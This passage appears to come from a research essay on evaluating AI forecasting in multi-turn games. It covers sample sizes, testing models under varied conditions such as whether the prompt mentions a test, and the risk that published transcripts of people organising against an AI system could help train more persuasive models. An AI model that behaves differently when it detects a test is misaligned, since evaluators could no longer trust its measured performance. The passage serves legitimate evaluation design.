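independent forecasts. A five-turn game with one scored forecast a turn would have to run 33 times. Asking more questions each turn would reduce this number, though less than one might hope, because answers from the same game tend to go together. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 48 teams of experts, so the scale is feasible, if expensive.

Researchers should test the strongest models available, both with a plain prompt and with special training and good tools. They should also vary the deadline, the scoring rule and whether the prompt mentions a test. If a model forecast well under only one of these conditions, that result would be a poor predictor of its performance under the others.

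Even then, the players wouldn't be defending their own jobs or country, and their moves could become training material. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because conversations labelled with their effects could help someone train a more persuasive model. A detailed record of how people organise against an AI system, and of which forecasts about them came true, would carry a similar risk. Researchers could publish only the scores, but outsiders would then find the results harder to check.
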